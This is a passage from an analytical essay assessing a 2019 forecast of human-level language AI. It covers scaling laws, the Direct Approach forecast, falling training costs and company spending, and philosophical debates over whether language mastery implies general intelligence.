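The best ratio was about 20 tokens for each parameter, and the best use of a hundred times the compute was about ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Kaplan and colleagues' results had implied about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text. Part of the disagreement arose because the adjustments made in training should shrink over a run, and they had used the same schedule for long and short runs. This made training on less text look less effective than it was. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching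 to the new ratio cut the compute needed by a factor of between 1.75 and 4, depending on the model's size.

The ratio of 20 is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, developers often train a small model on far more text than this ratio calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run.

The formula has had to be corrected. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and two colleagues, including Barnett, reconstructed the data from Hoffmann and colleagues' graphs and found that the published values did not fit that data. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the printed numbers were rounded enough to distort predictions. The published margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit agreed with the ratio of about 20, which Hoffmann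 and colleagues had also reached by two other methods, so the advice to developers did not change.

A forecast relies more heavily on the formula than that advice does. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that scaling laws usually hold the architecture and training data fixed, and that changing either can change the laws' form and values. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. In one comparison, its errors were about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's when predicting far beyond the models used for the fit, but in another the two did almost equally well.

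### The Direct Approach

If loss never reaches *E*, a model would need infinite compute to meet a threshold set at the entropy of text. In 2023 Barnett accepted this criticism of his earlier method and replaced it. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how close to *E* a model has to come. They called their answer the Direct Approach because it is based on the loss itself, while Ajeya Cotra's well-known rival forecast relied on comparisons with the brain and evolution.

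The projection starts by assuming that if a judge cannot tell a model's scientific papers from scientists' papers, the model must be about as good at writing them, because the judge would have noticed any defect. A model can also be competent without imitating people well, just as a program can play Go superbly in a style that no person would use. So the compute needed for imitation should be an upper limit on the compute needed for competence.

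To turn the loss into a length of text, suppose a judge knows exactly how probable each token is for a person and for the model, and starts with even odds on which of them wrote the text. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. If the writer is a person, the log odds move towards the right answer by an average of L − E nats per token, which is the divergence between the model and human text.

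The judge stops on becoming 90% sure, when the odds are 9 to 1 one way or the other. The logarithm of 9 is 2.197. A judge who stops at 90% is right nine times in ten, so the average movement towards the right answer is

0.9 × 2.197 − 0.1 × 2.197 = 1.758 nats

The average length of text the judge needs is 1.758 divided by the gap. With a gap of 0.01 nats per token, that is about 176 tokens.

Real judges are slower than an ideal judge because they miss most of the available evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person extracts a fixed fraction of it. A judge who is fifty times slower than the ideal one needs about 8,800 tokens, more than the roughly 5,600 they estimate for a typical scientific paper.

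The scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach each gap. With Hoffmann and colleagues' printed values, and compute divided optimally between parameters and text, the gap is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154. Halving the gap therefore takes about 90 times as much compute.

| Gap above E (nats per token) | Ideal judge | Judge 50 times slower | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
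| 0.25, about Chinchilla's | 7 tokens | 350 tokens | 5 × 10²³ |
| 0.1 | 18 tokens | 880 tokens | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.01 | 176 tokens | 8,800 tokens | 6 × 10³² |
| 0.001 | 1,758 tokens | 88,000 tokens | 2 × 10³⁹ |

With the methods of 2022, a model that could write a whole paper that passes for a scientist's would therefore need about a billion times as much compute as Chinchilla and about 180,000 times as much text.

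### From compute to a date

The values for the judge's slowness and the required length of text are guesses, not experimental results. Colleagues of Barnett and Besiroglu at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gave them in an internal poll. Their median for the slowness was 53, with a 70% range from about 10 to 290. For the length of text, they gave an 80% range from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

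Epoch AI combined these guesses with projections of spending, chips and better algorithms to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This is a much harder milestone than the human-level language software in Barnett's 2019 post. The model's median date was 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 10% chance after 2084. Epoch AI warned that these results did not represent its staff's overall view. Barnett thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting, though still better than the existing alternatives.

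The date depends heavily on the settings. Because the method gives an upper limit, Epoch AI lowered the compute requirements towards 10²⁵ FLOP, using its judgement to decide how far. For example, a requirement of 10³² becomes 10³⁰. Convergence Analysis, another research group, tried other plausible values for the slowness and the length of text, some of which moved the median decades later. When it used the corrected scaling law in a version of the model, the date moved earlier.

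Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the model with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Epoch AI's own settings at the time gave a median of 2036. The predictions of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, gave 2065, and those of the tournament's experts gave 2052. The later dates came mainly from predictions of slower growth in spending and slower progress in algorithms. All three results used the same theory linking loss to competence, so people who accept that theory can still reach dates nearly three decades apart.

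### Does indistinguishable mean competent?

The basic assumption is most convincing for an ideal judge, who would notice any defect, and less convincing for a slow one. The worse the judge, the longer the model can go undetected and the earlier the forecast date. But a judge who misses 98% of the evidence may also miss invented data or a faulty proof. A paper with fabricated results can look just like one that reports a real experiment.

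A single number for slowness also doesn't account for the kind of mistake the model makes. A model might be perfect except that one token in a hundred, at random, is gibberish that no person would write. Its gap above *E* is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. By the formula, a judge fifty times slower than the ideal needs 8,800 tokens to catch it, but any reader would notice the first piece of gibberish, after about a hundred tokens on average. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment that could expose such problems. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who had written it, so that researchers could check whether the slowdown is constant.

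Data quality is a separate problem. The loss is an average over a huge mixture of web text, so a model can lower it by getting better at predicting advertisements without getting better at science. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the scaling law they used describes one model design and one dataset. Even a model that imitated the web perfectly would reproduce its mistakes. In 2021 Barnett noted that the most likely continuation of a page claiming to prove a famous unsolved theorem is a crank's proof, even if a correct proof exists.

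Projecting to a gap of 0.01 nats also means extrapolating to models trained with a billion times Chinchilla's compute. An error of 0.02 in the estimate of *E* would be twice the size of that gap.

The Direct Approach assumes that a model becomes competent by imitating people more and more closely. The most important objection for current systems is that post-training by reward deliberately moves a model away from imitation and can still make it more competent. Such training let a small model write more coherent news summaries than a far larger base model. A model trained to solve problems could likewise become better at them than people while still writing text that anyone would recognise as a machine's.

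The Direct Approach claims only an upper limit, so this does not refute it, but the limit becomes much less informative because competence may arrive long before imitation does. How much earlier depends on the task. Rewards are easy to define for a maths problem with a known answer but hard to define for a good history book, so the shortcut may help much less with the book.

### What forecasters expected

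Another way to estimate the date, besides extrapolating a loss, is to survey people. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 predicted that AI would write a bestseller in 2034, so it is too early to judge their forecast. Writing a bestseller is also an imperfect test of language ability, since it requires buyers as well as good prose.

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check. In 2021, 73 experienced forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla had scored 67.6%, passing the June 2023 prediction fifteen months early. Chinchilla achieved this with no more compute than Gopher, by dividing that compute better between parameters and training text.

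One missed forecast about an exam, rather than professional work, does not prove that forecasters are always too cautious. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave less than a 4% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the Direct Approach gave 53% with their predictions as inputs. For the tournament's experts, the figures were 16% and 65%. Both groups counted AI as transformative only if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year, so they could have expected excellent language software and still doubted that it would have such an effect.

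## Estimating the cost

Barnett's estimate of the cost combines three numbers. Replicating GPT-2 took about $50,000 of computing time in 2019, and he expected that price to fall tenfold within twenty years, to $5,000. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. A high estimate of the number of synapses in a human brain, the connections through which nerve cells pass signals, is 300 trillion. A model with one parameter for each synapse would be 200,000 times the size of GPT-2, so if cost grows in line with size, it comes to

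$5,000 × 200,000 = $1 billion

At the 2019 price, the same calculation gives $10 billion, twice Barnett's upper limit of $5 billion, so his limit depended on prices falling.

### The price of a GPT-2

The starting figure was about right. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who writes small programs for training language models. Karpathy estimated that OpenAI's original training run would have cost about $43,000, based on using 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each.

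Karpathy has also trained models of the same ability at decreasing cost. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* covers his 2024 attempt. The later runs in the table use his program *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025). Willison's *nanochat* (2025) describes the program's first release.

| Date | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (OpenAI) | 168 hours | $43,000 |
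| 2024 | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | 12 hours | about $290 |
| January 2026 | 3 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | 2 hours | $48 |

RepoPilot, a website that summarises code projects, lists a still faster run of 1.65 hours from later in March, which would cost about $40. The price had therefore fallen to about a hundredth of Barnett's $5,000 with thirteen of his twenty years left. Karpathy estimates that the price fell about 2.5-fold a year on average, a rate that would have taken it below $5,000 in less than three years.

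These are prices for repeating something people already know how to do. They cover chip rental for one successful run, but not the experiments that led to it. The *nanochat* models match GPT-2 only on a combined score from 22 tests, so they may be worse at something the tests don't measure.

Better hardware helped, as Barnett had expected. But the March 2026 run was twelve times as fast as the 2024 run on the same kind of machine, one with eight Nvidia H100 chips, so nearly all of that gain must have come from better programming and better training text. One change to the training text in March 2026 cut the time from 2.8 hours to 2.

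### More parameters need more text

Barnett's multiplication by 200,000 erred in the other direction, making the estimate too low. He knew that cost might not grow in proportion to the number of parameters, but thought it would come close because a Transformer's work can be shared among many chips. Sharing the work makes training faster but doesn't reduce the total amount of computation, which grows with the length of the training text as well as the size of the model.

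By the rule from the previous section, training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, and the best use of a budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 300 trillion parameters would then need 6 quadrillion tokens, over four thousand times as many as Chinchilla had:

6 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 10³¹ FLOP

If the text grows 200,000-fold along with the model, the compute grows 200,000 × 200,000 = 40 billion-fold. Nobody knew the ratio of 20 in 2019. Kaplan and colleagues published results a few months later that implied much less extra text, but even that amount would have multiplied Barnett's billion by about ninety.

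Real training runs have used far less than 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million and used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, one of the strongest models when it came out in July 2025. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used in training, so the run used at most about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Barnett's model would need roughly 12,000 times as much.

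Dividing Grok 4's cost by that maximum gives the price per operation used in the last column of the table. In practice, chips often do less than half the operations they could, so the true costs at 2025 prices would be higher.

| Parameters | Tokens, at 20 each | Compute (FLOP) | Cost by Barnett's method | Cost at Grok 4's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 3 × 10²⁰ | $5,000 | $150 |
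| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | $230,000 | $330,000 |
| 3 trillion | 60 trillion | 10²⁷ | $10 million | $600 million |
| 300 trillion | 6 quadrillion | 10³¹ | $1 billion | $6 trillion |

Barnett's method overestimates the cost of small models because it misses most of the fall in prices, and underestimates the cost of large ones because it leaves out the extra text. Its estimate for the model he had in mind is about 6,000 times too low.

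### Synapses and parameters

Nobody has built a model with 300 trillion parameters, and the language tests in earlier sections did not require one. The LLaMa model that often passed for human in San Diego has 405 billion parameters, about one for every 740 synapses. The version of GPT-3 that matched paid freelancers at summarising news has at most 175 billion. The model whose summaries people preferred to those written by Reddit users has 1.3 billion, slightly fewer than GPT-2.

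Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models now, but training compute sets a rough limit. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with Grok 4's compute could train a model of at most about 2.7 trillion parameters, or one for every 110 synapses. With the same compute, a larger model would have to be trained on less text. Some models also use only part of their parameters for each token, so their total could be several times higher, though still well below the number of synapses, 300 trillion.

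Parameters are somewhat like synapses. A synapse passes a signal on more or less strongly, and its strength changes with experience, much as a parameter multiplies a number and changes in training. If one parameter can do the work of one synapse, and training can find the right settings, 300 trillion parameters should be enough to master language, because the brain does so with that many synapses. Both conditions are assumptions. A synapse has timing and chemistry that a single number leaves out, and a brain starts with a structure that evolution shaped.

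Even if both conditions hold, the synapse count gives only an upper bound on the number of parameters needed. Much of the brain is used for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, and there is no reason to expect a program that only handles text to need a counterpart for all of it. A person learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a model trains on, so the brain may be using its extra connections to learn from less data. The small size of today's models therefore doesn't prove that one parameter can replace a hundred synapses.

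Uncertainty about synapses also greatly affects the estimate, because compute grows with the square of the model's size. Starting from 100 trillion synapses, another common figure, would cut the compute by a factor of nine. Assuming that one parameter could replace a hundred synapses would cut it by a factor of 10,000.

### How the errors cancelled

If a model like Grok 4 counts as human-level at language, then reaching that level cost $490 million, which is below even Barnett's lower figure of $1 billion and would be lower still in 2019 dollars. It plausibly counts by the weaker of his two standards, since models of its generation passed for people in short chats and outscored specialists on science exams. Whether it meets the stricter standard, a comparison with careful professionals, remains unsettled.

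His billion is about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4 because two large errors mostly cancel out. The synapse-sized model would cost about 6,000 times what he calculated, but a model like Grok 4 takes about 12,000 times less compute than the synapse-sized one.

Correcting only one of the errors would have made the estimate worse. Including the extra text but keeping the synapse count would have raised the estimate to trillions of dollars, and a reader might have concluded that no one could afford human-level language software for decades. With the right model size but Barnett's method unchanged, the estimated cost of a 405-billion-parameter model would have been $1.4 million.

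This was mostly luck. Suppose two steps in an estimate have independent errors, each typically a factor of a thousand in either direction. (More exactly, the base-10 logarithm of each error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.) The product of the two steps will be within a factor of two of the truth only about 6% of the time.

A looser conclusion is much more likely to be right. Barnett mainly needed the cost to be modest compared with what governments and large companies can raise. If the true cost had been a hundred times his estimate, it would still have been less than the $150 billion he cited for the International Space Station. Under the same assumptions, an estimate is less than a hundred times too low about 68% of the time, which gives his conclusion some support but is far from enough to settle it.

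An estimate of this kind is therefore more useful for ruling out extreme claims than for giving a price. Giving a range for each input would have been more honest, because it would have shown that the answer could be anywhere from thousands of dollars to trillions. The total turned out close, but that is no reason to trust the synapse count in later forecasts.

### From one training run to a company's budget

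The cost of the most expensive training runs has risen even as the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen, because developers have spent the savings, and more, on larger runs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. In a chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, the record cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. It has therefore roughly doubled each year, which is somewhat slower than before.

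A single training run is only part of the cost of producing a model. Cottier and colleagues found that chips and staff were the two largest costs for models such as GPT-4. Companies also need compute for experiments. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax and found that final training runs were a small share of research spending at all three. A leading company has to find out for itself which ideas work at large scale, while companies behind it can copy the ones that do.

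Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) breaks down Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of the year by use. The table compares the two largest parts with other kinds of AI spending.

| What the money pays for | Amount |
|---|---|
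| One training run (Grok 4) | $490 million |
| Anthropic's training, research and internal use, six months | at least $5.9 billion |
| Running Claude for Anthropic's customers, six months | $2.4 billion |
| Building a one-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion |
| Investment by the largest cloud companies, 2026 | nearly $700 billion |

The data-centre figure comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and the cloud companies' total comes from Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Neither figure is the cost of a single model, because the data centre can serve many models for years and the cloud companies' total includes buildings and power that will come into use later.

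Barnett started from the price of computing time for one replication, so his estimate should be compared with the $490 million rather than the $700 billion. If his estimate is read as the whole cost of inventing such a system, including research, it was too low. Anthropic alone spent more than five billion dollars on training, research and internal use in six months.

### Whether the incentive was enough

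Barnett's fourth claim was that human-level language software would be worth an investment of several billion dollars. Investors have since put in far more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, which is nearly the cost of the space station. Anthropic's share sale in November raised over $107 billion more and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

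Investors can be wrong about what a technology is worth, so revenue is better evidence. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, an article in the payments-industry publication *The Paypers*, repeats a Reuters report, attributed to an unnamed source, that OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of $50 billion a year by October. By either figure, customers were each year paying several times Barnett's $5 billion.

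They were paying partly for help with writing software, not only for the memos and summaries he had in mind. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of Anthropic's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. So the market for language ability alone was probably smaller than these totals, although no company reports the two separately.

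Profit is less certain. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing that served its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier, but research spending still left it with an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter, then a loss of $567 million in the third after a one-off, non-cash charge of $2 billion.

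Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70 billion due within a year. Tom's Hardware calculates that its five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, so revenue must keep growing quickly for these deals to pay off.

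These investments may not pay off. Barnett's claim would still hold, because it requires only that someone have enough incentive to pay for the first such systems, and companies have already paid for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Heavy losses would matter more for the stricter standard if the systems that meet it need another round of much larger spending.

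## Whether mastery of language requires general ability

Barnett's reason for calling human-level language software a general intelligence was that language is a rich, real-world task. He left it there, but a fuller argument would go roughly like this:

1. A system with human-level language ability can answer questions about, summarise and discuss anything that people can put into words.
2. Doing so requires knowledge of the world, the ability to draw inferences, and some idea of what other people know and want.
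3. The system must therefore have these abilities, and since they apply to almost every subject, it has general ability.

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle gives an example of the inferences involved. A man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but most people will say he didn't, because they know how restaurants work and how angry customers behave.

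### Language as an AI-complete problem

Researchers have long called language understanding "AI-complete" or "AI-hard", meaning that a program that solved it could solve the other problems of artificial intelligence too. The terms are modeled on ones from the theory of computation, where mathematicians can prove that a fast method for one problem would yield fast methods for a whole class, but nobody has proved anything like this about language. Mahoney (2009), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, calls "AI-hard" an informal term and applies it only to text problems, not to vision or robotics.

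One of his examples is speech recognition. "Recognize speech" sounds almost the same as "reckon eyes peach", so a program has to determine which of them a person is more likely to say. In a difficult case, the right choice could depend on any fact about the world. But programs turned out to need only statistics, not general knowledge, to do well on ordinary speech, just as they turned out not to need common sense to score highly on the Winograd schemas.

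### Mahoney's argument from text prediction

A more precise argument comes from Mahoney's *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), which claims that a program able to predict text perfectly could pass Turing's test. Mahoney spelled out the main step on his later page. Suppose a program can compute P(s), the probability that people produce the text s, for every possible text. Let q be a conversation that ends in a question, and let a be a possible answer. The probability that a person would give that answer is

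P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

where qa is the conversation followed by the answer. If one conversation in a million opens with "What colour is the sky?", and seven in ten million open with that question followed by "Blue", the probability of "Blue" as an answer is 0.7. The program can choose its answers at the same rates as people do, which leaves the judge nothing to go on. Most questions in a real conversation are new, so counting past conversations would not work. A language model can still compute the ratio by multiplying its probabilities for each token of the answer.

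Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human player have the same probabilities in mind. Real people differ, but he argues that this helps the machine, because a judge who expects people to vary will forgive an odd answer.

A machine can also win without predicting perfectly. In the 1999 paper, the judge picks as the human whichever player's answers are less surprising on average. Suppose people asked for the colour of a rose say "red" 60% of the time, "pink" 30% and "white" 10%, and the judge knows this. The human player's answers average 1.30 bits of surprise, while those of a machine that always answers "red" average 0.74 bits, so the judge takes the machine for the human. GPT-4.5 similarly beat the human players in San Diego even though it was distinguishable from them.

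Mahoney's argument holds for a perfect predictor, which would have to predict how a physicist answers a physics question and how a widow answers a letter of condolence. But no real model is perfect, and the argument doesn't establish how much general ability an imperfect one would have. Mahoney believed that if a program could compress his Wikipedia text as well as people can predict it, the program would have solved the problem of building a language model. Judging by the measurements of Shlegeris and colleagues, even the smallest GPT-2 probably met that standard, yet it had little general ability.

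### The Chinese room

Searle objects that a program could pass every test of conversation and still understand nothing. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. Following the rules, he identifies the incoming symbols by shape alone and hands out other symbols in response. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

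The most common answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle responds that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not know that a certain symbol means "hamburger".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a further reply by the philosopher David Cole. If someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers will express the memories and opinions of someone the program has in effect created, rather than Searle's own. So Searle's failure to understand Chinese doesn't prove that this other mind fails to understand it.

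This reply identifies a gap in Searle's argument but doesn't establish that the other mind exists. The dispute depends on what counts as understanding. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, notes that people who agree that language models have passed the test still disagree about whether the models are intelligent. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, holds that whether chatbots understand language depends on the criteria for understanding, and that they may understand it in their own way.

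Searle's argument does little to weaken a claim about competence, because he assumes that the room's answers are as good as a person's. Anyone who defines general intelligence by competence can accept his argument and still call the room generally intelligent.

### The octopus

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, go further than Searle, arguing that a program trained only on text cannot learn meaning and that a sensitive enough test would reveal this failure. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use the expressions to convey. Intents are usually about something outside language, such as a window that someone wants opened. Training text contains the expressions but not the intents, so in their view a program cannot learn how the two are connected.

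In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one speaker's replies. Then it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. The octopus handles small talk well, but when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, it can only offer stock praise. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to say.

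Bender and Koller put the bear question to a half-size version of GPT-2. One of its answers was to punch the bear and then run to the store. They also had it continue "Three plus five equals", and none of five attempts gave eight. They argued that such problems were beyond any pure language model.

The claim about arithmetic was already wrong when the paper appeared in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, another model trained only to predict text. Shown some worked examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers about 80% of the time. OpenAI searched the training text for the three-digit sums and found fewer than 1% of them, so memorization cannot explain the result.

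One can still hold that GPT-3 did the sums without knowing what numbers are. Bender and Koller argue similarly that if a program learned to translate well by training on separate texts in two languages, perhaps accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This argument preserves their claim about meaning but gives up their prediction that the octopus would fail, which is the part that matters for Barnett's forecast.

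In 2022, the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill of DeepMind responded to the claim about meaning by arguing that much of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, or how the concept relates to others. For example, there is no object to point at for "Tuesday", and knowing what the word means is largely knowing that it follows Monday and belongs to a week. Text contains much information about such relations. On this view, determining whether a model has grasped a meaning requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, and knowing that it was trained on text is not enough.

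Conceptual role is less convincing for "coconut", since the octopus could not pick one out from a pile of fruit. Mahoney had suggested that this gap would not matter in a conversation, because he thought people can acquire in words any knowledge they can test in words. A blind person, for example, can correctly say that the sky is blue after being told so. The gap would matter to anyone who counts seeing and handling things as part of general intelligence. Bender and Koller allow that training on text combined with photographs could teach a model some meaning, so their argument doesn't apply to the many recent models that have also trained on images.

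### Learning a board from lists of moves

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a network can learn about something it encounters only through symbols. They trained a small Transformer on millions of games of Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by surrounding them. Each game was a list of moves, such as "D3". The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but its predicted next move was legal well over 99% of the time.

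To find out how, the researchers trained a second, smaller network to work out the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The second network was wrong for under 2% of squares. When the researchers changed that activity as if a disc had switched colour, the first network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. So the Transformer had built a model of the board and was using it to predict moves, rather than just memorising sequences. A 2023 follow-up by Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the representation was simpler than it had looked, because the network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, not whether it was black or white.

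This is good evidence against the claim that training on symbols can never teach a program about what the symbols describe. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language, because Othello has 64 squares and exact rules. Learned models of messier subjects can also be wrong. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained Transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their predictions contained roads that did not exist. Networks trained on efficient routes often failed when they had to take a detour.

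In a survey of natural language processing researchers in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. For models also trained on images or other data, 67% agreed. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding.

### Form and function

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, criticise the habit of treating fluent language as proof of thought. They distinguish formal from functional competence. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, including oddities such as "a beautiful five days in New York", where "a" comes before a plural. Functional competence is using language to achieve things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge and social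 skill.

A network of brain areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow logical arguments or think about other people's mental states. People with global aphasia, usually caused by a stroke, have lost nearly all language, but some can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

Mahowald and colleagues conclude that models had nearly reached human level in the form of English, but that their functional competence remained patchy. GPT-2 already wrote mostly grammatical sentences. One passage it wrote to explain the meaning of life, which includes the words "people are just machines", is well formed but makes little sense. *Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the distinction between form and functional competence is useful whether or not one accepts its basis in the brain.

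The aphasia cases show that people can think without language. The argument from language to general ability would be weakened if someone could also discuss any subject without thinking, but the brain evidence doesn't show that. Mahowald and colleagues say that using language well requires functional competence. A program with only formal competence would not be general. But the tasks Barnett had in mind, such as summarising a report or answering a client's question, take functional competence, so his forecast has to include it.

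Pei Wang, who has worked on general-purpose AI since before the rise of deep learning, doubts that language models reason at all. In *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, he points out that a logical inference, such as "if A is B and B is C, then A is C", holds whatever its subject. ChatGPT reasoned well in some cases and badly in others, often depending on how much training data it had. He took this as a sign that it was imitating people's reasoning. But people also reason unevenly. In a well-known card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people fail to check a rule about letters and numbers correctly, though many succeed when the same puzzle is about underage drinking. ChatGPT's unevenness is a weakness, but it doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT isn't reasoning.

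### Programming and mathematics

A commenter on Barnett's post predicted that human-level language ability would bring human-level programming ability, which is easier to check than any claim about understanding. The commenter also expected a program with this ability to do mathematical research, because it could continue a research diary as a mathematician would, by matching patterns it had seen before.

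The claim that mastery of language requires general ability is true by definition in one sense, because a program would have to do mathematics to continue any mathematician's diary as well as the mathematician could. The claim is more interesting if it means that a program that became skilled with ordinary language would gain the other skills too.

Language models can now program, and businesses pay large sums for this ability. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) thinks that language models only behave as if they were intelligent, but he accepts that this hardly matters for code, which either runs or doesn't. He thinks it matters far more when language has to convey something, such as the experience of police brutality.

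OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported in July 2025 that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, which about one in ten contestants won. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Because the problems were new, the result is hard to reconcile with Wang's description of such systems as summarising other people's solutions. But Olympiad problems take only hours and are known to have solutions, so the result falls short of the research ability that the commenter predicted. Models have improved since then.

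These successes don't show that the models' mathematical ability came from skill with language, because the models were also trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind said it had used this method on problem-solving and proofs, and had also given its model a collection of good solutions.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an experiment that shows how much such training can matter. The company took a base model and rewarded it mainly for correct answers to problems that a program could check. The model's score on a set of American competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its writing did not improve along with its mathematics. The trained model mixed languages and was often hard to read.

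So the commenter's prediction was largely right, but the reasoning behind it was only partly right. Text prediction gave the base model some mathematical ability. This kind of training needs that ability, because a program can reward correct solutions only if the model sometimes produces them. But most of the final score came from practice at mathematics. A fairer test of the prediction would compare people with a model that was fluent in ordinary language but had received no rewards for solving problems. Judging by DeepSeek's figures, such a model would do much worse than the systems companies now sell.

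### If a system passes by narrower means

A system might pass language tests without the knowledge and reasoning they seem to require. How this affects the argument for generality depends on how widely the system's methods work.

Some methods work only on the test. The reading programs that looked for a sentence resembling the question failed when one irrelevant addition was made to the paragraph. Such programs don't have human-level language ability, and the test didn't measure it, so their scores are not evidence against the claim that real mastery requires general ability.

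Other methods might work on any subject people can raise, yet be quite unlike human thought. The claim that mastery requires human-like knowledge and inference would then be false. But a system using these methods would still be competent across all those subjects, so it would meet a definition of general intelligence based on competence. A store of ready-made replies could not achieve this. As Bender and Koller point out, people constantly say new things, so the store would have to be infinite.

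Current models fall somewhere between these cases. They can solve new mathematics problems that no simple shortcut could solve, but the models that Laban and colleagues tested in 2025 did much worse when a user revealed a task over several messages. Good scores on some uses of language are therefore poor evidence of ability in others, so each use needs its own test. Even a system that passed all these tests would have shown its ability only in what people can test with words. Mahoney's own examples of what such tests leave out are swimming and recognising a face or an unfamiliar smell.

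## Applying definitions of general intelligence

A hypothetical program summarises, answers questions and converses as well as fluent adults do, but it reads and writes only text. Its parameters stop changing when training ends, and it writes only when a user sends it something. Barnett did not specify these limits, but GPT-2, on which he based his forecast, had all of them. He would call the program a general intelligence. Other definitions lead to quite different verdicts, both on this program and on the strongest systems of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

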